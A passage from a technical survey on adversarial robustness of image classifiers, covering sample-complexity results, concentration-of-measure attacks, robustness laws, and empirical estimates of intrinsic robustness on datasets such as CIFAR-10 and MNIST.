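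*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) compares several classes and ways of learning. Parity functions, which report whether a chosen subset of bits contains an odd number of ones, are learnable no matter how many bits the adversary may flip. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all strings, so 10,007 uniformly random examples are enough to identify a parity on 10,000 bits with probability 99%. But if the distribution of inputs can be arbitrary, no non-trivial class is robustly learnable against an adversary who flips even one bit, because the flip may produce strings that training never covered. Corrupted-instance bounds, such as those of Cullina and colleagues, hold for arbitrary distributions.

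Gourdeau shows that a learner who can ask for the labels of strings near its training examples still needs exponentially many queries in the adversary's budget b to robustly learn conjunctions. Many classes become robustly learnable for every distribution if the learner can ask whether its classifier is correct everywhere within distance b of a training example and receive a counterexample if not. If the query radius is smaller than b, robust learning for every distribution is impossible for conjunctions and larger classes.

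### Attacks in polynomial time

A learner with few examples therefore makes errors that lie close to most inputs, but an attacker still has to find them. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) gave the first general algorithm for doing so, for inputs with n independent coordinates under the Hamming distance. If the error rate is a positive constant, the algorithm finds an error from almost every input in polynomial time by changing on the order of √n coordinates. It requires only the ability to sample inputs and look up the classifier's predictions and the true labels, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the classifier works.

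The algorithm goes through the coordinates of the input in order. At each step it estimates q, the probability of ending in the error region if the remaining coordinates are random. At the start q is the error rate ε, and at the end it is 0 or 1. The algorithm replaces a coordinate with the value that maximizes q if this would raise q by at least λ, or if the coordinate's own value would lower q by at least λ, where λ is about 1/√n. Otherwise it leaves the coordinate alone.

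The attack works poorly when the error rate ε is small. If ε is below λ, a single coordinate can take q to zero without triggering a change, after which the attack cannot succeed. The error rate must be well above (log n)/√n to keep the number of changes below order n.

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, solve the problem by measuring changes in q as ratios. Their algorithm replaces a coordinate when this would multiply q by at least e^λ, or when the coordinate's own value would divide q by at least that much. As a result, q never reaches zero, and since it must end at 0 or 1, it ends at 1. Over the whole run, ln q rises by ln(1/ε). Each replacement contributes a gain of λ, and the coordinates left alone lose at most λ²/2 each on average, so

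$$\lambda \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{changes}] - \frac{n\lambda^2}{2} \leq \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

The best choice of λ gives an average of at most √(2n ln(1/ε)) changes. For ε = 1% and n = 10,000, this bound is 303. The smallest possible average against the most robust error region on fair bits is about 117.

This calculation assumes that the algorithm knows q exactly. In practice it has to estimate q by completing the string at random many times and counting how often the result is an error, which takes longer as q gets smaller. Etesami and colleagues therefore stop the algorithm if q falls far below ε, and prove that this rarely happens. To succeed on all but a fraction δ of inputs, the full version makes on the order of √(n ln(1/(εδ))) changes and runs in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. Up to a constant factor, no attack can guarantee success with fewer changes. The attack is therefore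 still efficient when the error rate is one over a polynomial in n, which is the usual result of learning from polynomially many examples.

The random completions are useful even though most are far from the original input. Etesami and colleagues prove that an algorithm can need exponentially many queries if it looks up only points close to the original, or if it fixes all its queries in advance. The need for true labels is a more practical obstacle. For photographs, someone would have to label a great many synthetic images, most of them probably meaningless.

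Etesami and colleagues also cover Gaussian inputs when distance is the sum of the changes to all coordinates. They represent each coordinate by n random bits, whose number of ones is approximately Gaussian, and run the attack on the resulting n² bits.

### A problem that resists bounded attackers

Independent coordinates are essential here. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) construct a learning problem in which errors exist near many inputs but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time attacker can use them.

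The construction starts with any problem that has an accurate but vulnerable classifier, and attaches a short digital signature to each input x. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but producing one for a different input requires a secret key. The new classifier checks the signature, rejects the input if it is invalid, and otherwise uses the old classifier. An attacker who changes x to a nearby misclassified input x' also needs a valid signature for x'. An attacker with unlimited computing time can find one by trying all possibilities, and the total change is still small because the signature is short, but a polynomial-time attacker cannot forge one.

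The classifier needs the public key, which an ordinary learner would not have. Garg and colleagues therefore generate a new pair of keys for each input and attach the public key as well. They encode this key with an error-correcting code, so that an attacker can't replace it without making more changes than the budget allows. In a second construction, the classifier must give one of two labels and can't reject any input. Its risk is almost zero against computationally bounded attackers and about one half against unbounded ones.

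The construction doesn't contradict the polynomial-time attacks, which require independent coordinates, because a signature depends on the rest of the input. The construction is also artificial, because natural images don't come with signatures. Garg and colleagues reply that there was previously no proof that computational hardness could help robustness, and they leave open whether it does for images. They also prove a converse, that if computationally bounded attackers do worse than unbounded ones on a problem whose inputs are easy to sample, then some problems in NP are hard on average. This holds because checking a proposed adversarial example is easy, so only the search for one can be hard.

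### Robustness and model size

Isoperimetry also yields a lower bound on the number of parameters a robust model needs. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider models that output a number and measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, where a smaller L means more robustness. If a model with p parameters fits m noisy examples in n dimensions more closely than the noise level, then L is at least of order √(mn/p), up to logarithmic factors. A model with about as many parameters as examples therefore has an L of at least order √n, and a constant L requires at least about mn parameters.

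The assumption, called isoperimetry, is that every L-Lipschitz function f satisfies

$$\Pr\left[|f - \mathbb{E}f| \geq t\right] \leq 2e^{-nt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

for a constant c. Up to constants, this is the condition for a normal Lévy family with typical distances of about 1.

A counting argument explains the formula. Take a fixed L-Lipschitz function, and multiply its deviation from the mean at each training input by the random noise in that input's label. To fit the noise, these m products must sum to order m. Since each deviation is only of order L/√n, the probability of this is about exp(−mn/L²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters, each stored to moderate precision, can represent about e^p functions, so one of them is likely to fit the noise only if p is at least of order mn/L².

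von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extend the law to classifiers, whose outputs jump from one label to another and therefore have no finite Lipschitz constant. They use class stability S instead, the average distance from an input to the nearest one with a different prediction. Their theorem assumes isoperimetry, a connected input space, a finite class of e^p classifiers with p ≥ m, and enough label noise or misspecification that every classifier in the class has a true error rate of at least ε. If a classifier's training error is lower than the smallest of these true error rates by at least ε, then with high probability

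$$S < \max\left\{\frac{3K}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{cp}{mn}},\ \sqrt{\frac{8c}{n}\ln\frac{6K}{\varepsilon}}\right\},$$

where K is an absolute constant. A stability comparable to typical distances therefore again requires about mn parameters.

Under the same assumption, however, concentration already limits S for any number of parameters. If the inputs are Gaussian with typical distances of about 1, no classifier that gives each of two labels to half of the inputs can have a stability above 0.80/√n, the value for a half-space through the centre. Unless K is below 0.2, the second term in the formula is larger than this, so the new law does not limit S any further for such classifiers.

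The classifiers that the law does restrict give almost every input the same label. For example, a classifier could answer +1 everywhere except within 0.5 of a training example labelled −1. It fits all the training data, and its stability is about 0.9 because random Gaussian inputs are about 1.4 apart. Storing the centres of the balls around these examples takes up to mn numbers, which agrees with the law. But on new data, this classifier almost always answers +1. Extra parameters alone can't make a useful classifier highly stable on a single isoperimetric distribution. Von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to mixtures of such distributions. Mixtures are more relevant because separate clusters allow a classifier to be both accurate and stable.

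A second version of the law covers infinite classes of networks that compute a continuous score and output its sign. It replaces S with the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant, and still requires about mn parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, to at least 99% training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, stability rose with network width and then levelled off, and test accuracy followed a similar pattern. This agrees with the law but is weak evidence for it, since other causes could produce the same trend. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also only about 50%.

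The size of these networks relative to mn depends on how we count dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so mn is about 154 million. The largest of the fully connected networks had about 36 million parameters. But the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 is at most about 22. If we use that in place of n, the requirement falls to at most 1.1 million parameters, and even the narrowest eight-layer network that reached 99% training accuracy had slightly more than that.

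## Measuring concentration in image data

The distribution of photographs has no known formula, so nobody can prove how fast a set of photographs expands. But a large collection of photographs is a sample from that distribution, which is enough for a partial answer. *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, by Saeed Mahloujifar, Xiao Zhang, Mohammad Mahmoody and David Evans, gives a method for estimating this rate from a sample. Zhang and Evans then contributed to three more studies, each of which changed the estimate.

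All four studies are about the smallest adversarial risk that is possible at a given error rate ε and budget b:

$$h(\varepsilon, b) = \inf\{\mu(E_b) : \mu(E) \geq \varepsilon\}.$$

The function h extends the concentration function to any starting probability, since α(b) = 1 − h(1/2, b). Every classifier with an error rate of at least ε has an adversarial risk of at least h(ε, b). The highest robust accuracy such classifiers can reach is therefore 1 − h(ε, b), which the four researchers call the intrinsic robustness of the distribution. It depends on the images, the distance, the error rate and the budget, but not on any network or training method.

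### Searching for a set that expands slowly

The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix an error rate and a budget. For CIFAR-10, a typical choice is 5% and a change of at most 8/255 in any pixel value.
2. Split the images at random into two halves.
3. Choose a family of simple sets, such as unions of ten balls.
4. In the first half, look for the set in the family that contains at least 5% of the images and whose expansion contains as few as possible.
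5. In the second half, count the images in that set and in its expansion.

The third step is necessary because a search over all sets would always appear to find one with a small expansion. Suppose we draw 10,000 uniformly random points from the cube with 3,072 dimensions. With a Euclidean budget of 2.4, every set with 1% of the probability expands to at least 99%. But the sampled points are about 22.6 apart, so we could pick any 100 of them as our set, and its expansion would contain none of the other 9,900, giving a measured expansion of 1%. A family of simple sets can't pick out individual points like this, provided the expanded sets are simple too. The second half of the data also protects against this error, since a set made of 100 separate points would contain none of the new images.

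*Empirically Measuring Concentration* uses a different family for each distance. For Euclidean distance, the sets are unions of balls, and the algorithm places the balls one at a time. For ℓ∞ distance, the error region is everything outside a number of boxes. A clustering algorithm groups images from the dense parts of the data, and each box encloses one group, which leaves the more unusual images outside as errors. Expanding this region by b is easy to calculate because it amounts to moving every side of every box inwards by b. (If boxes overlap, this can overstate the expansion but never understates it.)

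Enough balls or boxes can approximate any set, but a larger family also makes it easier to fit chance features of the sample. The number of shapes therefore has to grow slowly with the number of images. If it does, the best value in the family converges to the true h(ε, b). This convergence requires unlimited data and a perfect search, neither of which is available in practice.

### What a search can establish

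Any set that passes the test on new images puts an upper limit on the risk that concentration makes unavoidable. If a set contains 5% of the images and its expansion contains only 10%, then h(5%, b) is at most 10%, apart from sampling error. A classifier that erred on exactly that set would have a robust accuracy of 90%.

If a search finds no slowly expanding set, that is only weak evidence that every set expands quickly. There may be a slowly expanding set outside the family, or one inside it that the algorithm missed. Prescott and colleagues separate three sources of error. The restriction to a family and an imperfect search both push the estimate above the true h. The finite sample can push it either way, which is why the final count uses new images.

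They also tested the box method on 30,000 standard Gaussian vectors with 784 coordinates, a case where the smallest possible expansion is known. With an ℓ∞ budget of 1, a region holding 5% of the probability must expand to at least 25.95%, but the best region the box method found expanded to 89.75%. For regions holding half of the probability, the minimum is 84.13%, but every region the method found expanded to 100%. These results greatly overestimate how concentrated the space is.

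### Half-spaces

Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with half-spaces, sets of the form w·x + c ≤ 0. These are the slowest-expanding sets for many Gaussian distributions, and the distance from a point outside the half-space to its edge has an exact formula:

$$d_p(x, H) = \frac{w \cdot x + c}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

The expansion of a half-space is another half-space, shifted by b‖w‖_q. The half-space grows slowly if the images vary a lot in the direction w and ‖w‖_q is small. For ℓ∞ distance, q is 1, so ‖w‖_q is the sum of the absolute weights on the pixels. For a given Euclidean length of w, this sum is smallest when all the weight is on one pixel.

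The algorithm takes the principal components of the images, which are directions of large variation, and raises their entries to various powers. Higher powers concentrate the weight on fewer pixels. For each resulting direction, it sets c so that the half-space contains the required share of images. It then keeps the direction whose half-space expands least.

On the Gaussian test, this method found a set with probability 5.20% whose expansion had probability 26.37%, very close to the best possible. The table shows the two methods' results on real images with ℓ∞ budgets. Every percentage in the table comes from images the search hadn't used.

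| Images | Budget | Boxes: region | Boxes: expansion | Half-space: region | Half-space: expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.23% | 3.64% | 1.22% | 1.35% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% | 7.24% | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.21% | 9.92% | 1.27% | 1.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72% | 8.13% | 5.14% | 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% | 18.13% | 5.22% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% | 28.83% | 5.19% | 7.34% |
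| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.13% | 17.46% | 5.24% | 8.01% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.83% | 10.17% | 5.23% | 5.56% |

The change matters most for MNIST. The adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues were the usual standard when the box method appeared. At a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, their network's error rate rose from about 1% to about 11% under attack. The box estimate of 7.24% left open the possibility that concentration caused more than half of that increase. With the half-space estimate of 1.75%, it can account for about a twentieth. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the corresponding network failed on more than half of the images, so there was a large gap even with the boxes. (That network also had an ordinary error rate of about 13%, well above the 5% used in the table.)

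The CIFAR-10 result leaves almost no room for improvement. An expansion can't be smaller than the set it starts from, so h(5%, 8/255) lies between 5% and about 6.3%, and the intrinsic robustness is between 93.7% and 95%. The 6.3% limit comes from counting how many of 30,000 new images fall in one fixed half-space, which has a standard error of only about 0.14 percentage points. It doesn't depend on the general theorem on half-spaces, which would need on the order of n log n/δ² images to guarantee an accuracy of δ for every half-space at once. For CIFAR-10 and δ = 1%, that is about 250 million images even if the constant is only 1.

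### Pixel limits and Euclidean distance

Under the ℓ∞ distance, independent pixels would produce numbers similar to these. If pixel values were independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.25, the exact value of h(5%, 8/255) would be 6.4%. The 6.28% measured for CIFAR-10 therefore shows that concentration forces little risk under this popular test, but it doesn't show that photographs are less concentrated than independent pixels.

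Euclidean distance does separate the two cases. At a budget of 0.5, as calculated earlier, an error region placed to expand as little as possible grows many times over if pixels are independent, but barely grows if they have the spectrum of CIFAR-10. The large common variations in photographs, such as overall brightness, allow an error region that a small Euclidean change can hardly enlarge.

### Estimates from generative models

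The search for slowly expanding sets gives a lower limit on intrinsic robustness. In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried to find an upper limit. Like Fawzi and colleagues, they assumed that a generator turns Gaussian noise into images, but they gave each class its own generator, which allows gaps between the classes.

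Suppose that class i has a share p_i of the images, that the classifier's error rate on it is ε_i, and that its generator stretches distances by at most L_i near almost every latent point. Gaussian isoperimetry within each class then gives

$$\mathrm{Risk}_b \geq \sum_i p_i\, \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon_i) + \frac{b}{L_i}\right) - \delta,$$

where δ is the probability of the latent points at which the stretching limit fails. For classifiers with 5% error in every class and b equal to the largest L_i, robust accuracy can't be much above 74%.

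Separate generators need to stretch distances much less than a single one. Zhang and colleagues estimated an L of 27 for a single generator of all ten MNIST digits, but only about 8 to 10 for the digits 0 to 4 with a conditional generator. With the single generator, the earlier theorem of Fawzi and colleagues gave no information for Euclidean budgets below 3.

They then trained robust networks on generated images, so that the networks' results and the calculated limits would apply to the same distribution. One set imitated the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the other, ImageNet10, imitated ten classes of ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels. The table compares the best of these networks at each budget with the limits, which assume errors of 1.5% on the digits and 15% on ImageNet10.

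| Euclidean budget | Digits: best network | Digits: limit | ImageNet10: best network | ImageNet10: limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 98.2% | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| 2 | 83.5% | 97.8% | 49.1% | 81.8% |
| 3 | 58.9% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 80.0% |

The printed limits are probably too low, for two reasons. First, Zhang and colleagues estimated L by comparing each latent point with 2,000 random neighbours and taking the largest stretch. In a space of 100 or more dimensions, random neighbours rarely lie in the direction of greatest stretch, so this method underestimates L and sets the limit on robustness too low. Second, the figures match the version of the theorem that assumes the same error rate in every class, but a classifier with 15% error overall could get one class entirely wrong and half of another. Recalculating for this case, with an L of about 15, raises the last limit from 80% to about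 84%. Correcting either problem widens the gap between the networks and the limit.

The networks' weak robustness might still come from a limit that the theorem does not capture. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured how often an adversary could fool the same networks using only images that the generator can produce. They show that this in-distribution robustness is a lower limit on intrinsic robustness. A classifier that makes the same errors as a network on generated images, but is right about every other array of pixels, has a full adversarial risk equal to the network's in-distribution risk. The measured in-distribution robustness was much higher than the ordinary robustness, and on ImageNet10 it came close to the theoretical limit. In-distribution attacks are hard to find, though, and any that the search missed would make the networks look more robust than they are.

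This approach replaces uncertainty about the sets with uncertainty about the generator. If the generated digits are smoother or less varied than real ones, the limit applies to an easier or harder problem than MNIST.

### Errors that a classifier would plausibly make

A half-space of very dark images may expand slowly, but we have no particular reason to expect a trained network to misclassify exactly those images. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) illustrate the problem with two Gaussian classes on either side of a boundary. They prove that the slowest-expanding error region is a half-space at the far end of one class, where the inputs are easiest to classify.

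The location of the errors noticeably affects the risk even in one dimension. Suppose the classes have means of −2 and 2, standard deviations of 1 and a boundary at 0. If a classifier has a 1% error rate and its errors lie at the far end of one class, a budget of 0.5 raises the risk to 3.0%. If the same error rate comes from placing the boundary slightly too far to one side, that budget raises the risk to 7.5%.

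To exclude implausible error regions, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, which records the labels that many people gave to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They define the label uncertainty of an image as

$$1 - (\text{share of people who chose the official label}) + (\text{largest share for any other label}).$$

An image scores 0 if everyone agrees with its official label. If the official label is cat, and 70% of people see a cat and 20% see a dog, the score is 0.5. An even split between two labels scores 1, and an image that everyone labels differently from the dataset scores 2. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7.

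Networks make more errors on ambiguous images. The average ambiguity score over all test images is below 0.1, but the images misclassified by the leading robust networks at the time had averages between 0.17 and 0.23. Zhang and Evans therefore repeated the search with balls and boxes, allowing only error regions with an average score of at least 0.17. For an ordinary error rate of 8% and a budget of 8/255, the estimated limit on robust accuracy fell from about 90% to about 82%.

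They describe 82% as roughly the most one can hope for, but the search can't establish this. It found a plausible error region that would leave 82% robust accuracy, and a better one may exist. Some of the drop from the 90% estimate could also come from the change of family, since that estimate used half-spaces. The earlier CIFAR-10 results show that boxes can miss slowly expanding sets by more than ten percentage points.

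The constraint on label uncertainty is also weaker than it sounds. If about a tenth of an error region consists of images with a score near 1 and the rest is typical, the average reaches 0.17. Such a region could be built by adding fewer than 1% of all images, chosen for their ambiguity, to a half-space. For the total expansion to reach 18%, the added set would have to grow about tenfold. That seems unlikely if changes of 8/255 hardly affect how people see an image, because the neighbours of ambiguous images would then be fairly ambiguous too. The true limit under the constraint may therefore be closer to 90%.

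Zhang and Evans suggest that ambiguous images may explain vulnerability better than concentration does, but their experiment with a network that can decline to answer suggests that ambiguity plays a modest role. When the network skipped the 2% of images with scores above 0.7, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the largest gain possible from skipping 2%. The network was therefore failing on most of those images, but they accounted for only a small share of its failures.

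### How far trained networks are from the limits

The best network that Zhang and Evans compared with their limits had about 92% ordinary accuracy and 66% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a loss of 26 percentage points under attack. Concentration can account for at most about 2 of these points, because the half-space limit is 90%. The ambiguity constraint lowers the limit to 82% and so accounts for at most 8 more. Even if 82% is the correct limit, 16 points remain unexplained.

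Networks have improved since then. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that a larger network, trained on a lot of synthetic data, reached about 94% ordinary accuracy and 74% robust accuracy at the same budget. Attacks still lower accuracy by about 20 points, and the half-space result for a 5% error rate suggests that concentration makes only one or two of those points unavoidable.

Part of the remaining loss may come from the test, which compares the prediction with the original image's label. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90% because some of the altered images no longer fit their labels. This mismatch is a failure of truth proximity. If that small study is right, a classifier that agrees with people can score at most about 90% on the benchmark, and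 a network with 74% is still well short of that.

The gap shows that the distribution of these images doesn't make the observed vulnerability unavoidable, but it doesn't show that anyone can train a network to close it. The nearly optimal classifier used in the half-space estimate gives the true label everywhere outside the half-space, so building it would require already having a perfect classifier.

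Geometry may still contribute to the networks' failures despite the gap. A half-space containing 5% of CIFAR-10 expands to about 6%, while the 2024 network's errors, which have a similar probability, expand to about 26%. The network's errors are evidently spread out so that they are close to many more images. Concentration theorems describe the best-placed errors, so they can't explain why training leaves errors so badly placed.

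Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the earlier estimates used only low-resolution images and didn't measure how concentration changes as the resolution of the same images increases. MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs are far smaller than the images people normally take or share.

### Arguing back from a robust classifier

By the concentration theorem, a classifier's adversarial risk at budget b can be below one half only if its error rate is at most α(b). A robust classifier that still makes errors is therefore evidence that its inputs aren't strongly concentrated.

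We can get a much better bound by using the predictions instead of the errors. Suppose there are ten equally common labels and a network keeps the correct prediction under attack on a share R of the inputs. Divide the labels into two groups of five, and let A contain the inputs with predictions in one group, chosen so that A has at least half of the probability. Every robustly classified input in the other group is more than b away from A, or else an adversary could have moved it into A and changed the prediction. If the two groups are about equally robust, these inputs have probability R/2. They all lie outside the b-expansion of A, so

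$$\alpha(b) \geq \frac{R}{2} \quad\text{approximately}.$$

The next table applies this to the best networks on the generated images of Zhang and colleagues. The last column gives the upper bound on α for uniformly random points in a cube with any number of pixels, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Euclidean budget | Digits: α at least | ImageNet10: α at least | Uniform cube: α at most |
|---|---|---|---|
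| 1 | 47% | 34% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 42% | 25% | 0.0002% |
| 3 | 29% | 14% | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |

The attacks used to measure robust accuracy may have missed some errors, so the figures in the middle columns could be too high. A certified defence would remove this doubt by proving, for individual images, that no change within the budget alters the prediction. But a better attack would have to succeed on almost every image for the digits to resemble points in the cube.

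The same argument works with a person as the classifier, so it doesn't depend on anyone having built a robust network. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals and four are vehicles, so the set of images that a careful person calls animals has a probability of about 60%. If no change within the budget would make that person mistake a vehicle for an animal, all the vehicles lie outside the expansion of this set, and α(b) is about 40%. The assumption about people is hard to test because the usual attacks require calculating how a classifier responds to each pixel. The people in the 2024 study looked at images designed to fool a network, and changes designed to fool people might have fooled them more often.

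These bounds come from the separation between classes, but the argument from errors also applies to the distribution within each class. One of the adversarially trained networks misclassified 2.8% of the generated digits without an attack and 41.1% at a budget of 3. For a digit with these average rates, the concentration function of the class at 3 is at least 2.8%, again far more than in the cube. If the class were Gaussian, it would need a standard deviation of at least 1.8 in its most variable direction, compared with 0.29 for independent uniform pixels.

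## Data confined to a small part of the input space

An array of random pixel values almost always looks like static, so photographs must occupy a very small part of the cube of all possible images. Several researchers see this as a reason to doubt that concentration theorems apply to photographs. The doubt is justified for theorems that start from the volume of the cube. The best known of these comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*

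### A theorem for bounded densities

Suppose the inputs of class c have a probability density on the unit cube, and let U be its largest value. The cube has volume 1, so a uniform density equals 1 everywhere, and U measures how crowded the class is at its densest point. Suppose also that the classifier gives label c to at most half of the cube's volume. Shafahi and colleagues prove that a random input from class c is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance b, with probability at least

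$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi b^2}}{2\pi b}.$$

(The printed theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues noticed the slip, which comes from a Gaussian tail bound that lacks a factor of 1/2.)

The proof applies concentration to the cube instead of the data. The inputs that do not get label c fill at least half of the cube, so their b-expansion misses a volume of at most exp(−πb²)/(2πb). Every safe input of class c lies in this missed region, and the class's probability there is at most U times the region's volume.

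The theorem uses the corrupted-instance condition, so it also covers classifiers without errors, but it requires a bound on U. The table shows the budget at which it guarantees 99% for images with 3,072 values. For comparison, two random points in the cube are about 22.6 apart.

| Largest density U | Budget for a 99% guarantee |
|---|---|
| 2 (a class that evenly fills half of the cube) | 1.04 |
| exp(0.01n), about 10¹³ | 3.2 |
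| exp(0.1n), about 10¹³³ | 9.9 |
| 2ⁿ, about 10⁹²⁵ | 26.0 |

If U grows like exp(an), the guarantee begins only at a budget of about √(an/π), a fixed fraction of the typical distance. The class in the last row uses half of each pixel's range, which is not an extreme restriction. For such a class, the theorem guarantees nothing until the budget is large enough for the adversary to replace an image with an unrelated one.

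*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raised a similar objection, that the natural examples of a class may be a tiny fraction of the inputs a network assigns to that class, and may all lie far from the boundary.

Shafahi and colleagues address the case where images lie on a low-dimensional surface and U is infinite. They suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the data a positive volume, and then attacking the noisy images. This makes U finite but still large. Noise of up to 8/255 in either direction spreads a pixel over only a sixteenth of its range, so U is roughly 16 to the power of the number of missing dimensions.

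### Enlarged digits

To separate the effect of dimension from that of the data, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a k × k block of identical pixels. They prove that this does not fundamentally change how susceptible the digits are to adversarial examples. If every classifier of the original digits has adversarial examples within distance b for a share p of a class, then every classifier of the enlarged digits has them within kb for the same share, and the converse also holds.

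A classifier for large digits can also label small ones if we first enlarge them, which multiplies the length of any change by k. Conversely, a classifier for small digits can label large ones if we first average each block, which divides the length of any change by at least k. The large images are k times as long as the small ones, so the adversary needs the same relative change.

Networks with ordinary training did not follow this rule and became easier to fool as the digits grew. After adversarial training, the curves of susceptibility against budget doubled in width from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels, and doubled again at 112 × 112. Shafahi and colleagues therefore suspect that these networks operate near the fundamental limit. But the doubling shows only that training worked about equally well at each size, since a network that reached half of the best possible robustness at every size would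 produce the same pattern.

They also compared 56 × 56 digits, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Dimension can't explain this difference because it is nearly the same for both. Shafahi and colleagues attribute at least part of the difference to the greater complexity of photographs, which they associate with a smaller U. But they did not measure U, and the difference may also arise because photographs of animals and vehicles are harder to classify than digits.

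### When a robust classifier exists

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, formalised the objection in two theorems. They call a distribution "concentrated" when almost all of its probability lies in a set of exponentially small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues renamed the property "localised" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

The first theorem shows that low adversarial risk requires at least one class to be localised. The inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, at least b away from its surface. If a classifier's adversarial risk at budget b is at most δ, then at least one class has 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most V exp(−nb), where V is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. The theorem again uses the corrupted-instance condition to define a successful attack.

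For the proof, note that the total risk is an average over the classes, so some class k has a risk of at most δ. Let A be the region with label k, and let S be the part of A that is at least b away from everything outside A. The robustly classified inputs of class k lie in S, so S has at least 1 − δ of the class's probability. Expanding S by b doesn't take it outside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a classical bound on the volume of a sum of two sets,

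$$\mathrm{Vol}(A)^{1/n} \geq \mathrm{Vol}(S)^{1/n} + b\,\mathrm{Vol}(\text{unit ball})^{1/n}.$$

The unit ball is at least as large as A, so Vol(S) is at most (1 − b)ⁿ Vol(A), which is at most exp(−nb) Vol(A).

This condition is weaker than it sounds. Shrinking a shape by a fraction b in every direction multiplies its volume by (1 − b)ⁿ. If the data stay at least b away from the surface of the ball, every class is therefore already confined to (1 − b)ⁿ of the ball's volume, whether or not a robust classifier exists. If the classifier gives label k to a tenth of the ball, the theorem's bound for class k is only ten times smaller than this.

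Localisation is also not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small set. The second theorem therefore also requires the classes to be separated. Suppose each class k has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set S_k and at most γ within 2b of the other classes' sets. Pal and colleagues call this strong concentration (strong localisation in this report) and prove that some classifier then has an adversarial risk of at most δ + γ.

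The classifier gives label k to every point within b of S_k and more than b from all the other sets. If an input in S_k is more than 2b from the other sets, moving it a distance b leaves it within b of S_k and more than b from the others, so it keeps label k. Such inputs account for at least 1 − δ − γ of the class's probability.

This proof uses only the separation of the sets, not their volume. The separation condition is also almost necessary. Suppose a classifier has a risk of at most δ on every class, and let S_k be the inputs at least b inside its region for label k. Points from two of these sets can't be within 2b of each other, because the midpoint would then have both labels, so the sets satisfy the condition with γ = δ. Strong localisation is thus nearly equivalent to the existence of a robust classifier, and the difficult part is finding out whether real classes satisfy it.

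### A class around one point of a sphere

Pal and colleagues give an example on the unit sphere. The inputs of class 1 lie within distance 0.1 of a point P, measured along the surface, and all distances from 0 to 0.1 are equally likely. Class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally common. The density of class 1 is infinite at P, so the spherical version of the bounded-density theorem gives no guarantee.

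The classifier that cuts the sphere at distance 0.1 from P makes no errors. An adversary with a budget b of up to 0.1 can push a fraction 10b of class 1 across the boundary, but in high dimensions almost none of class 2. The total risk is therefore about 5b, or 5% at a budget of 0.01.

Class 2 covers almost the whole sphere, so it isn't localised, and it is as strongly concentrated as any class on a sphere can be. It is still almost perfectly safe, because the only region with the other label is tiny and far from nearly all of Class 2's points. This doesn't contradict the necessity theorem, because that theorem relied on the edge of the ball and a sphere has no edge.

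The safety of class 2 depends on the classifier labelling it correctly. If the classifier errs on 1% of class 2, on a sphere of dimension 10,001, then a perturbation of at most 0.05 is enough to move more than 99% of class 2 to an error, wherever those errors are. A robust classifier exists for this distribution, but the theorem on error regions still applies to every classifier that mislabels a noticeable share of class 2.

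In a second example, two classes fill thin slabs that cross inside a cube. Pal and colleagues show that the risk is at most half the thickness of a slab plus twice the budget b. If each slab has 0.34% of the cube's volume, the risk at a budget of 0.01 is at most 2.3% in any dimension. The slabs' share of the cube doesn't shrink as the dimension grows, so this example also has a robust classifier even though the data's volume isn't exponentially small.

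These theorems provide no general way to learn a robust classifier, but Pal and colleagues construct one for data near a few low-dimensional linear subspaces. It approximates an input by a combination of a few training images and can classify it by a majority vote among their labels. They prove that its answer stays the same throughout a polyhedron around the input, which can extend far in some directions. The construction needs training images that lie exactly on the subspaces, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets might not have this structure.

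### Photographs in a box

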